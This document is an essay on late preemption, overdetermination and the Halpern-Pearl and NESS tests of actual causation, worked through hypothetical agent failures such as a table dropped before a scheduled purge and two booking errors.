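# Late preemption and overdetermination among the steps of one agent trajectory

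## Trajectories, causal models and the but-for test

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works on a task by taking a series of actions. It runs a command or queries a database, then uses the result to choose its next action. A trajectory is the ordered record of one agent's observations and actions from the start of a task to its outcome, and a step is one action at one position in that record. When the task fails, the people who maintain the agent want to know which step caused the failure, mostly so they can decide what to repair.

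Often a single step in a trajectory caused the failure, and the cause is clear. The cause is harder to identify when two steps would each have produced the same failure. The agent may have made two mistakes, either of which was enough, or a late action may have brought about a failure that an earlier action had already set in motion. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from philosophers and lawyers, who worked on it long before anyone built an agent, using assassins, fires and thrown stones as examples.

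### From a log to a causal model

An agent's log is a stream of messages, and somebody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. *SIRCA* (2026), which presents a method for finding the root causes of agent failures, does this by simple rules: a passage of reasoning is a step, a reply is a step, and a tool call forms one step together with the first unmatched tool result after it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a trajectory as

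τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where s₀ is the state from which the agent starts, each a is an action, each o is the tool result that follows it, and y scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The agent draws each action from its policy, the rule that leads from what it has seen so far to what it does next. For a language-model agent the policy is the model itself, along with whatever randomness there is in its sampling.

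A record like this contains only what happened. Working out what would have happened otherwise requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with one structural equation each. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of the others. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language because it works in only one direction. If a forest burns when lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match, then F = max(L, M), but setting the forest alight in some third way does not make lightning strike. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and a setting of these variables, called a context, represents the background conditions. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, explains that if no variable influences itself through a loop, each context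 gives exactly one solution, because the equations can be solved in order, starting with the variables that depend on nothing else in the model.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to sequences of decisions. The decision process in the title is a standard model of several agents who each see part of a shared environment, and a single agent is its simplest case. The variables are the states of the environment, the agent's observations, the information it carries forward, and its actions. Each is a deterministic function of other variables and a noise term. For example, an action is Aₜ = g(Iₜ, Uₜ), where I is the agent's information and U is the noise term. All the randomness is in the noise terms, so once their values are fixed, the model generates exactly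 one trajectory.

Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that two models can match on how often an agent takes each action but differ on what it would have done on a particular occasion, so the choice of model can change which step counts as a cause. This does no harm in small examples, because the modeller writes the equations. Halpern and Hitchcock worry that, even there, the modeller chooses the variables, although the world determines which equations are correct for those variables.

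An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while the other equations stay as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The knob is on high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone forces the flame to low from outside, the meat comes out rare, but the knob is still on high. Because changes only carry forward, an intervention on one step of a trajectory leaves every earlier step as recorded and may alter any later step.

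### The test on three steps

The but-for test counts a step as a cause of a failure if the failure would not have occurred without that step. In the model, the step and the failure must both be actual, and some intervention that changes the step's value must remove the failure. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, courts deciding tort cases probably rely on this test more than on any other.

Take an agent that fills in a customs form. At step 1 it enters the addressee, at step 2 the weight and at step 3 the declared value. An online portal then checks the whole form and rejects it if any entry is invalid. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be 1 when the corresponding entry is invalid and 0 when it is fine, and let F be 1 if the portal rejects the form. With ∨ for "or", the equation for the outcome is

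F = E₁ ∨ E₂ ∨ E₃

Suppose the agent gives the weight in pounds, which the portal rejects, and gets the rest right. The actual values are E₁ = 0, E₂ = 1 and E₃ = 0, so F = 1. Setting E₂ to 0 gives F = 0, so step 2 passes the test. Steps 1 and 3 were already correct, and making either of them wrong leaves F at 1, so neither passes. This matches the intuitive answer that step 2 alone caused the failure.

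If the agent also declares the value in a currency the portal does not accept, then E₃ = 1 as well. Setting E₂ to 0 gives F = 0 ∨ 0 ∨ 1 = 1, and setting E₃ to 0 gives F = 0 ∨ 1 ∨ 0 = 1. Neither step passes the but-for test, and step 1 fails as before. The agent made two errors that each guaranteed the portal's rejection of the form, yet by this test no single step caused it. Correcting both entries gives F = 0. Triantafyllou and colleagues allow sets of actions as causes, so the pair passes their version of the test, but this does not settle whether each step is itself a cause.

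The result also depends on which alternatives the model allows, even when the actual events are the same. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given nothing, she is a but-for cause, because Bob would have survived Jane's half dose. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, the two half doses would still have killed him, so neither woman is a but-for cause.

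A tool call has practically unlimited alternatives, and people who test agents choose among them differently. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete, replace or neutralize an event, rerun the agent from that point and compare the two outcomes. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) rejects deletion, arguing that a missing step puts the agent in a situation unlike any it normally meets, and instead samples a new action from the same policy. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for three small corrections per step and count the step as responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. This limits the but-for test's "some other value" to three candidates, so a step can also fail the test because the language model didn't propose the right correction.

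Dyrkolbotn finds it hard to see how the but-for test could be wrong when it identifies a cause; its problem is that it recognises too few causes. Halpern proves something close to the first point. Any individual but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the definition he developed with Judea Pearl, the best-known attempt to repair the test. A positive result is therefore fairly safe, but a negative one is weak evidence whenever there may be a second route to the same failure.

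### Three patterns of redundancy

The standard examples concern Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a window and never miss. The equations below follow *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021). S is 1 if Suzy throws, and SH is 1 if her stone hits. B and BH are the same variables for Billy. W is 1 if the window breaks. ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Pattern | Story | Equations | Resulting values |
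|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric overdetermination | Both throw, and the stones hit at the same moment | S = 1; B = 1; W = S ∨ B | W = 1 |
| Early preemption | Suzy throws; Billy would have thrown only if she had not | S = 1; B = ¬S; W = S ∨ B | B = 0, W = 1 |
| Late preemption | Both throw; Suzy's stone arrives first and Billy's flies through the empty frame | S = 1; B = 1; SH = S; BH = B ∧ ¬SH; W = SH ∨ BH | SH = 1, BH = 0, W = 1 |

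In symmetric overdetermination, two or more events are each sufficient for the outcome, and none stops another. In early preemption, the backup never starts because the first cause has already acted. In late preemption, both processes are under way, and one stops the other only by producing the outcome first.

Setting S to 0 leaves W at 1 in every row, so Suzy's throw never passes the but-for test. Billy's throw doesn't pass either. In the two cases of preemption, the test is right about Billy, whose stone broke nothing, but wrong about Suzy. Hitchcock traces recognition of this failure back to at least 1925. The symmetric case is less settled. Hitchcock reports that most people call both throws causes, but the philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the labels "early" and "late", thought that such cases elicit no clear judgement and make poor tests for a theory.

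SH and BH are mediators, variables between an action and the outcome that record whether the action's effect arrived. Without them, the last row reduces to W = S ∨ B with both throws at 1, the same equations as in the first row. A definition based on the equations and the actual values would then have to treat Suzy and Billy alike.

Suzy and Billy can throw in either order, or together, but one agent's steps happen in sequence, and this order limits which steps can preempt others. Suppose step i happens at time tᵢ and step j later, at tⱼ, and their effects take dᵢ and dⱼ to reach the outcome. The later step's effect arrives first only if tⱼ + dⱼ < tᵢ + dᵢ. A later step can therefore preempt an earlier one only when the earlier step's effect is delayed by more than the time between the steps plus dⱼ. If the earlier step takes effect at once, the failure has already happened by the time of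 the later step, so the later step cannot have caused it. For example, an agent might, at 17:00, schedule a confidential draft to go out to a client at 18:00, then send it by mistake at 17:10. The leak happens at 17:10, and the scheduled message reveals nothing new.

In the customs form example, the agent makes one error before the other, but the portal checks the entries together, so both errors take effect at the same moment. The order of the steps therefore makes no difference, and the case is symmetric. "Late" in "late preemption" refers to when the losing process is cut off, not to the position of the winning step in the trajectory. Early preemption requires a backup that is waiting and has not begun. Within one trajectory, the most likely backup is the agent's own policy, which might have taken the same action a step later.

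### What happens after the changed step

Any test that changes a step must also assume something about the continuation, meaning everything after that step. In a frozen continuation, the later actions stay as recorded, and Mahale uses this to isolate a step's direct effect. In a rerun, as in Shah's method, the same policy decides again from the changed step onward, with either fresh randomness or the noise of the original run. In an ideal continuation, correct actions replace the later ones. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* when they define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction turns the failed trajectory into a success.

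### Being a cause and ranking first

Whether a step is a cause is a separate question from how it ranks among the causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses flowers that die because nobody waters them while their owner is on holiday. Neither the gardener nor the Queen watered them, and the deaths depend equally on both omissions, yet most people blame only the gardener. One can say that the Queen's omission is not a cause, or that it is a cause nobody has any reason to mention. Lewis held the second view, that there are many causes and context determines which of them people pick out.

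Methods for agents differ in how much they focus on identifying causes or ranking them. Bonagiri and colleagues score a step 1 if some correction to it rescues the run and 0 otherwise, which identifies causes without ranking them. In most of the runs they repaired, one or two steps scored 1, and when there were two, the scores were tied. Other measures are graded, such as the degree of responsibility, a number from 0 to 1 that is lower the more other changes are needed before the step makes a difference.

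Two reasonable ways of ranking steps can disagree even when there is no redundancy. Mahale built a four-step chain in which two steps have no influence on the outcome, one retrieves a piece of information, and a final tool call copies the retrieved information with 90% probability and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. Shah's rule, which takes the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, chose the tool call in all 60 runs. A rule that takes the step with the largest effect, with later noise held at its actual values, chose the retrieval in 52 of them. Mahale does not consider this a fault in either rule, because Shah's is meant to find the point at which the outcome became inevitable, while the other is meant to find the step whose own action made the difference to the outcome.

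Benchmarks tend to build the ranking of causes into the label. Zhang and colleagues first define the set of all decisive errors in a trajectory and then, by a separate rule, name the earliest as the principal cause. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses transcripts labeled only with the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, so the label does not show whether there were other candidates. The order of the two operations matters for redundant failures, because choosing the earliest cause requires at least one cause, and the customs form with two bad entries and a frozen continuation has none.

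## A later deletion gets ahead of a scheduled purge

Suppose an agent is freeing disk space on a company's server. At step 3, in the morning, it schedules a purge for 18:00 and mistakenly includes the live customer table. At step 9, at 15:00, it mistakes the same table for an old copy and drops it, which deletes it immediately. When the purge runs at 18:00, it removes no customer data because the table is already gone. At 20:00 the billing program needs the data, which are missing.

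This is a case of late preemption. The purge was in the scheduler all afternoon and didn't delete the data only because they were already gone. Most people would say that step 9 caused the loss and step 3 did not, although step 3 would otherwise have caused it three hours later. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe the same pattern with two fires moving toward a house. If fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives, they would call fire A the actual cause, and they believe many juries would too, even if fire B would certainly have destroyed the house otherwise.

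Five variables are enough to model the case.

| Variable | Equation | Meaning of the value 1 | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S = 1 | Step 3 schedules the purge | 1 |
| D | D = 1 | Step 9 drops the table | 1 |
| L | L = D | The data are gone at 15:00 | 1 |
| P | P = S ∧ ¬L | The purge removes the data at 18:00 | 0 |
| F | F = L ∨ P | The data are missing at 20:00 | 1 |

Neither step passes the but-for test. Setting S to 0 leaves D and L at 1, so F = 1. Setting D to 0 makes L = 0 and P = 1, so F is still 1. F is 0 only when both steps are changed. These calculations use a frozen continuation. An agent that had never scheduled the purge might have acted differently afterward, but the puzzle arises without that complication. As with Suzy and Billy, a better account has to count step 9 as a cause without also counting step 3.

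### Chains of dependence

In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis (2000) reviews two of his earlier attempts at this problem and then offers a third. The first, from 1973, allows one event to cause another through intermediate events. In Hitchcock's version for structural equations, one event causes another if a sequence of variables connects them and each variable's actual value is a but-for cause of the next one's. A step can therefore cause an outcome that does not depend on it.

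This works when the backup stops early, as it would if the database cancelled every scheduled job on a table as soon as it accepted a drop command, before deleting anything. Then P = S ∧ ¬D, and the other equations stay the same. The failure still does not depend on step 9, because without the drop the purge would go ahead. But L depends on D, and F depends on L, because setting L to 0 describes a database that accepted the command, cancelled the purge and then failed to delete the table, which gives P = 0 and F = 0. This chain of dependence from D through L to F makes step 9 a cause.

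In the actual case the absence of the data stops the purge, so P = S ∧ ¬L. Setting L to 0 then gives P = 1 and F = 1, so F does not depend on L and the chain breaks at its last link. Going through the purge instead doesn't help, because although P is 0 because of the drop, the data would still be missing if P were 1. Adding more variables between the command and the loss doesn't help either, as Hitchcock notes for the stones. Whichever of them fails, the data survive until 18:00 and then the purge deletes them. The account therefore fails for the late version of the story, which differs from the early version by one letter in one equation.

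Relying on chains has counterintuitive results even where it works. In one of Hitchcock's examples, Suzy throws a stone at a window and Billy blocks it to protect the window. Her throw caused his block, and his block kept the window whole, so the chain makes her throw a cause of the window's survival. Most people find that wrong. Lewis accepts such verdicts, arguing that historians trace causes along chains in the same way and that moves often backfire. For an agent, this would mean that a reckless command that triggers a safeguard is among the causes of the data's survival.

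### Quasi-dependence

Lewis's second idea, from 1986, was that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, so the scheduled purge should be irrelevant. If the agent had dropped the same table at the same time and in the same way but had never scheduled a purge, the loss would have depended on the drop. The process leading from the command to the missing data is the same in that run as in the actual one, so if it is causal in one, it is causal in the other. Lewis called the relation between the loss and the drop in the actual run quasi-dependence.

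The comparison does not show that step 3 caused the loss. In a run where the agent schedules the purge and never drops the table, the loss depends on step 3, but the process includes a purge that deletes the data at 18:00, which did not happen in the actual run. Comparing whole processes matters here because both steps would pass if an investigator merely removed the rival step and then applied the but-for test.

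So quasi-dependence gives the answer most people want. Lewis gave it up because of a different kind of case, which he calls trumping. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers advance because of the major, whose order they would follow if the two conflicted. But they also hear the sergeant, and as far as anyone knows, nothing interrupts the effect of his order. The process therefore looks just like one in which he alone gives the command, so quasi-dependence would count his order as a cause. Lewis's reason for abandoning the idea does not apply to the purge case, where the preempted process visibly stops before it finishes. When reading logs, the problem with quasi-dependence is that someone has to judge whether two processes are alike enough, and it includes no procedure for doing so.

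### Influence

According to Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, the seemingly unsolvable problem of late preemption made Lewis abandon his original analysis. His new theory starts from an obvious feature of such cases. Without the drop at step 9, the data would have vanished at 18:00 instead of 15:00. If the 18:00 loss counts as a different event, then the 15:00 loss did depend on step 9. Lewis thinks this reply is sometimes right. For example, the outlaw Ned Kelly would have died sooner or later without his hanging, but it would have been a different death. Lewis rejects the reply as a general policy because people ordinarily accept that the same event could have happened a little later, and they cannot stop accepting this whenever a cause is hard to find.

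Lewis therefore leaves the identity of the event open and looks at its timing. The philosopher L. A. Paul proposed in 1998 that C causes E if, without C, E would have occurred later or not at all. By this rule, step 9 is a cause and step 3 is not, because without the purge, the loss would still have occurred at 15:00. Lewis extends the rule to cases where E would have occurred earlier or in a different manner, and he also allows the cause to vary. He defines an alteration of an event as a version of it, or a very similar event, that differs slightly in when or how it happens. C influences E if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of C would lead to alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. C causes E if a chain of one or more such influences connects them.

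The data vanish when the drop or the purge happens, whichever is earlier. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025) give the same rule for thrown stones in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*. If Suzy throws at time t_S and her stone takes n seconds to reach the bottle, while Billy throws at t_B and his takes k, the bottle shatters at min(t_S + n, t_B + k).

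| Change to one step, with the other as recorded | Time of the loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 15:00 |
| Step 9 drops the table at 14:30 | 14:30 |
| Step 9 drops the table at 16:00 | 16:00 |
| Step 9 drops a different table | 18:00 |
| Step 3 sets the purge for 17:00 | 15:00 |
| Step 3 leaves the customer table off the list | 15:00 |
| Step 3 sets the purge for 14:00 | 14:00 |

Step 9 ranks first because it has much more influence than step 3. But step 3 does not score zero, since setting the purge for 14:00 would change the outcome. Whether that counts as influence depends on whether a change of four hours is "not too distant". If the purge had been due at 15:05, moving it by six minutes would have been enough to change the outcome. Lewis acknowledges this, saying that influence comes in degrees and along several dimensions. This works for ranking steps, but a yes-or-no verdict requires someone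 to choose a cut-off.

If affecting the time of the loss is enough to make a step a cause, many other steps also count. Suppose a slow search at step 5 delayed the agent by forty seconds. Without it the drop would have come at 14:59:20, so the search affected when the data vanished, as would any step that takes time. Lewis discusses the same problem using a poisoned man whose dinner slows the poison, and answers that people may neglect negligible differences. Forty seconds is negligible compared with three hours. But if the purge had been due at 15:00:30, removing the drop would have delayed the loss by thirty seconds, and removing the search would have brought it forward by forty. Lewis says that if Billy's stone made about as much difference as Suzy's, it would be a joint cause. By the same reasoning the search would be a joint cause of the loss, but I doubt anyone repairing the agent would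 agree.

In *Causation, influence, and effluence*, Jonathan Schaffer argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In his example, Pam presses a button and Vic dies by electrocution. Schaffer takes it as obvious that Pam caused the death, whatever the pattern of influence, because a detective would explain the death by her action and a judge would blame her for it. Jovanović thinks Ned Hall's counterexample is stronger than Schaffer's because it lacks the stepwise influence that would let Lewis's theory reach the right answer through a chain.

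### Hastening and causing

A more basic worry is that changing when an outcome happens is not the same as causing it. In the best-known example, heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and in June lightning sets a forest alight. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett devised the case, and he thought no theory should persuade anyone that delaying a fire, even by a minute, is causing one. Lewis counts events that delay an outcome among its causes, so he has to accept that the rain caused the fire.

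Halpern and Pearl use a variable for the fire with three values: no fire, fire in May and fire in June. They therefore count the rain as a cause of the June fire but not of there being a fire, because without the rain the forest would have burned in May. They can also say directly that the rain caused a fire in June as opposed to May.

The same treatment looks wrong for step 9. If a single variable for the time of the loss replaces L, P and F, the drop causes a loss at 15:00 but not a loss by 20:00, since without it the loss comes at 18:00. The drop then has the same status as the rain. Anyone who thinks step 9 did more than change the time of the loss needs another way to distinguish the drop from the rain.

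Halpern and Pearl think a preempting cause does more than hasten its effect. They add to the story of the stones that Joe is disappointed on Tuesday night because he cannot drink his favourite cocktail from the broken bottle. He would have been disappointed at the same moment and in the same way if Billy's stone had broken it, so Suzy's throw caused his disappointment without hastening it. They conclude, against Paul, that hastening cannot be the basic principle. Likewise, the billing run fails at 20:00 whether the drop or the purge deleted the table. Lewis could reply that the drop causes the failure through a chain, since the drop influences the loss of the table and the loss influences the billing run. That reply works only if a loss after 20:00, or no loss at all, is a near enough alteration of a loss at 15:00.

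### Halpern's modified definition

Halpern's 2015 definition, which has three clauses, does not use the time of the outcome. He observes that people who argue that Suzy broke the bottle point to the fact that her stone hit it and Billy's did not. His definition therefore lets an investigator hold such facts about the actual run fixed while changing a candidate cause, but does not allow setting any other variable to a value it did not have in that run.

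- AC1: the candidate cause X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
- AC2: there is a set of variables W and an alternative value x′ such that, if one holds every variable in W at its actual value and sets X to x′, the outcome does not occur.
- AC3: no smaller part of the candidate cause satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 is needed because X may be several variables. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The witness consists of the set W, its actual values and the alternative x′. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

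The candidate cause is D = 1. Step 9 dropped the table and the data are missing, so AC1 holds. For AC2, we hold P at its actual value of 0 and set D to 0, which gives L = 0 and F = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. That is, given that the purge removed nothing, the data would have been there at 20:00 if the agent had not dropped the table. AC3 holds because the candidate is a single variable, so step 9 meets all three conditions and is a cause.

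Step 3 (S = 1) is not a cause, because it fails AC2. If S is set to 0, L is still 1 whichever of D, L and P are held at their actual values of 1, 1 and 0, since L is either held at 1 or made 1 by D. F is 1 whenever L is, so the loss still occurs. Steps 3 and 9 together are not a cause either. Changing both averts the loss, but AC3 excludes the pair because step 9 alone satisfies the other clauses, so step 3 is not even part of a cause.

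The April rain is still not a cause of the forest burning in a model with more variables. In this model, the May fire requires a May storm and no April rain, the June fire requires a June storm and no May fire, and the forest burns if either fire occurs. Without the rain, the forest burns in June if the May fire is held at its actual value of 0, and in May otherwise, so it burns for every choice of W. Unlike the rain, the drop started a process that deleted the data, so with P held at 0, the data survives if the drop is removed.

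Finding a set W that works takes some searching. For step 9, W can be any of the eight subsets of S, L and P, and only P alone and P with S work. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so probably no method stays fast on every large model.

### The same case without its mediators

The verdict depends on having the right mediators in the model. Substitute D for L in the equation for P, and then put both into the equation for F:

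F = L ∨ P = D ∨ (S ∧ ¬D) = S ∨ D

This is the equation for symmetric overdetermination, as it was for the stones without their mediators. Changing either step alone leaves F at 1, even with the other held at its actual value, so neither is a cause under the modified definition. The two steps together are a cause, and each is part of it. The model no longer includes the facts that the table disappeared at 15:00 and that the purge removed nothing. But Hitchcock calls a reduced model like this minimally adequate, because it has the right actual values and implies only true counterfactuals.

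Of the two mediators, the model needs only P to identify step 9 as a cause. If it keeps P and leaves out L, then P = S ∧ ¬D and F = D ∨ P, and step 9 still counts as a cause when P is held at 0. If it keeps L and leaves out P, then F = L ∨ S and the verdict is symmetric again. An investigator with the real log would therefore want the line that records how many rows the purge removed, since the line confirming the drop is not enough.

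Halpern and Pearl conclude from the example of the stones that, to argue that one event rather than another was the cause, one needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause. Lawyers use such a variable when they show that a bullet entered from the left, where one suspect stood. L meets this condition but is not enough by itself to decide the purge case, so the condition is not sufficient.

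The choice of mediator can change which step counts as the cause. Let Q = D ∧ ¬S and F = S ∨ Q. This also reduces to S ∨ D, but now Q is 0, and holding it there makes step 3 the cause instead of step 9. Halpern does something similar with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start. He adds a variable for "match without lightning", and the lightning becomes the only cause. He defends this dependence on the choice of variables because that choice expresses what the modeller cares about. The modeller has less freedom with the purge. If Q means that the drop deleted the data, the model contradicts the log, because Q is 0 in the model and the log shows that the drop did delete them.

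### Hall's complaint and the replies

Hall, whose version of the stone-throwing story Halpern and Pearl use, has complained that models of this kind misrepresent late preemption. Hitchcock cites Hall's 2007 criticism but does not answer it. Halpern and Pearl themselves raise a related objection, that the equation by which Suzy's hit prevents Billy's hit builds the desired answer into the problem. Someone could also object that her hit prevents his only by shattering the bottle.

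Their reply is to give the variables times and to use the same two equations at every moment. For the customer table, let Cₜ be 1 if some command to delete it takes effect at time t, Hₜ be 1 if that command actually removes data, and Mₜ be 1 if the data are missing at t. Then

Hₜ = Cₜ ∧ ¬Mₜ₋₁

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ ∨ Hₜ

where t − 1 is the previous moment in the model. A command removes data only if there are data to remove, and data that are missing stay missing. Neither equation mentions a particular step or favours one command over another. The story supplies the rest: the drop takes effect at 15:00, the purge at 18:00 and nothing at 20:00.

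| Case | Missing at 15:00 | Purge removes data at 18:00 | Missing at 18:00 | Missing at 20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without step 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without step 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Without step 9, purge's removal held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that step 9 is a cause of the data being missing at 20:00, and no choice of W makes step 3 a cause. Halpern remarks that adding times to the variables changes nothing essential in the analysis of the stones. The five-variable model of the purge already has this time-indexed form. L is the outcome at an earlier time, P is the removal at 18:00, and the loss itself blocks the purge. I think this is a good answer to the objection that the model misidentifies what prevents the purge.

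It assumes that missing data stay missing. Gladyshev and colleagues have to add the equivalent assumption for the bottle, because in their simplest timed model the bottle is whole again one moment after it shatters. Unlike a real bottle, a database can be restored. Suppose an administrator notices the loss and restores the table at 16:00, and the purge then deletes it at 18:00. Step 3 is now a but-for cause of the data being missing at 20:00, and step 9 is not a cause at all.

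A harder question is whether it makes sense to hold P at 0. In the situation that makes step 9 a cause, the purge is due and the table is there, but the purge doesn't delete it. This seems odd. Suppose that at step 9 the agent had moved the purge from 18:00 to 15:00 instead of dropping the table. Let R be 1 if the agent moves the purge and E be 1 if the purge deletes the data at 15:00. Then E = S ∧ R, P = S ∧ ¬E and F = E ∨ P. Step 3 is a but-for cause. But setting R to 0 and holding P at 0 also gives F = 0, so if we allow this, moving the purge is a cause of the data being missing at 20:00, even though it only brought forward a loss that step 3 had already arranged.

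Halpern has a further restriction for doubtful verdicts, taken from his work with Hitchcock. A witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened. A purge that skips a table on its list is not very normal, so the restriction could remove the verdict about moving the purge. But it would also remove the verdict about step 9 in the original case, because step 9 has no other witness there. The original Halpern-Pearl definition also allows S to be 0, which gives the drop an ordinary witness, a day on which the agent neither schedules the purge nor drops the table.

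In their example of two house fires, Halpern and Pearl test whether the house's destruction depends on fire A by imagining that firefighters arrive after fire A and before fire B. Holding P at 0 could likewise represent an operator cancelling the evening purge at 17:00, which is perfectly normal. This more favorable reading makes the verdict on the drop defensible, but it does the same for the verdict on moving the purge, so the modified definition still does not separate hastening a loss from causing it.

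### Missing by 15:00 and missing by 20:00

Much of the difficulty disappears if the outcome is defined as the data being missing by 15:00. Without step 9, the data would still have existed then, so step 9 passes the but-for test and needs no witness beyond the change itself. The same holds for every later deadline before 18:00. Step 3 fails the test for every deadline, and step 9 fails it from 18:00 on. Under the modified definition, step 9 is a cause for every deadline from 15:00 onward.

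Setting an early deadline changes the question. If the sales team needed the table for a report at 16:00, the drop did harm that the purge would not have done, and correcting step 9 alone would have saved the report. If only the billing run matters, correcting step 9 would have kept the table for three more hours but would not have saved the run. An evaluator who checks the database only once, at the end of the task, sees only the late outcome.

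Timestamps help only if they are fine enough to separate the two deletions. Gladyshev and colleagues stress that a timed model is usable only if one knows how much real time each step represents. If each step is an hour, the drop comes before the purge, but if each step is a day, both deletions take effect in the same step and the equation for the outcome is again S ∨ D.

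## Two booking errors, each enough to fail the task

The equation F = S ∨ D is a poor description of the two deletions because it doesn't show which one removed the data. An equation of this form can fully describe some other failures. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip in May within a fixed budget. At step 4 the agent buys a non-refundable fare for June. At step 11 it books a hotel that takes the trip €200 over budget. A May fare would have cost the same, so the overspending does not depend on the first mistake. When the agent finishes, a script checks the dates and the total, and fails the task if either is wrong.

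Let E₄ be 1 if step 4 gets the month wrong, and E₁₁ be 1 if step 11 breaks the budget. Task failure is then F = E₄ ∨ E₁₁, and all three variables are 1. As with the two bad entries on the customs form, the two errors pass the but-for test together, but neither passes it alone.

The script, like the customs portal, checks everything together at the end, so neither error preempts the other and the case is symmetric. Failing that check is a different outcome from success already being impossible by step 5. Step 4 is a but-for cause of the latter, since nothing the agent did afterward could have recovered the fare, and step 11 is not a cause of it at all.

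### Switching off the other error

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition lets an investigator hold other variables only at their actual values. The original definition, from 2001, also allows other values. As Halpern states it, the original has the same AC1 and AC3 but a longer AC2. The investigator divides the variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains the candidate X and is meant to describe the process leading from X to the outcome, and W contains everything else.

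- AC2(a): some setting w of W and some alternative value x′ of X together remove the outcome.
- AC2(b): with W at w and X at its actual value, the outcome occurs, and it still occurs if one resets any of the other variables in Z to their actual values.

For step 4, let W contain only E₁₁, and set E₁₁ to 0. Then E₄ = 0 gives F = 0, which satisfies AC2(a), and E₄ = 1 gives F = 1, which satisfies AC2(b). Step 4 is therefore a cause, and so is step 11, by the same argument with the steps swapped. Halpern and Pearl use this approach for two arsonists who each drop a match that would have burned down the whole forest on its own. To show that the first match was a cause, they suppose that the second was never lit, because otherwise the forest would have burned down with or without the first.

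Despite this freedom, AC2(b) still excludes preempted steps. In the purge case, without the drop at step 9, the loss depends on the purge that step 3 scheduled, so step 3 passes AC2(a). But the purge actually removed nothing, so P was 0. Resetting P to 0 gives F = 0 even with the purge scheduled, so step 3 fails AC2(b). The booking model has no variable like P, because both errors took effect.

The 2001 definition still counted too many things as causes. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading of the gun is a cause of the death, because the definition allows us to suppose that B shot and C did not. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version also requires the outcome to occur even when only some of the variables in W take their new values. If C does not shoot and B doesn't either, the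 prisoner lives, so A's loading of the gun is not a cause. Both versions give the same result for the bookings.

Under the modified definition, E₁₁ cannot be set to 0, so only the pair of errors is a cause, and each step is part of it, as in the purge model without its mediators. Halpern sees some merit in both verdicts. Under the original definition, each error is a cause, which matches how people ordinarily talk. But each is also a cause under that definition when the script fails the task only if both things are wrong (F = E₄ ∧ E₁₁). The modified definition distinguishes the two cases, because each step is a cause by itself when the failure requires both errors but only part of a cause when either is enough.

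### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Lawyers had their own repair for the but-for test, called the NESS test. In 1985 Richard Wright argued that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, hence the name. A step counts as a cause if some set of conditions that actually held was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without that step. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, who had developed a nearly identical test, and to the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

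Given the script's rules, the wrong month at step 4 is enough to fail the task. The rules alone do not guarantee a failure, so step 4 passes the NESS test, and step 11 passes by the same reasoning. The set containing both errors is also sufficient for failure, but neither error is necessary to that set, which is why the but-for test counts neither as a cause. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for test demands too strong a kind of necessity. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS test, as do a growing number of the courts that know of it.

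Whether step 3 counts as a cause of the loss depends on what "sufficient" means. Scheduling the purge guaranteed that the customer data would be missing at 20:00, so step 3 is a cause under a loose definition. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, gives six formal definitions of sufficiency and shows that one of them leads to the same mistake about Billy's stone. His preferred definition requires the candidate to guarantee the outcome through intermediate events that actually happened. Step 3 does not meet this requirement because the purge never removed the data.

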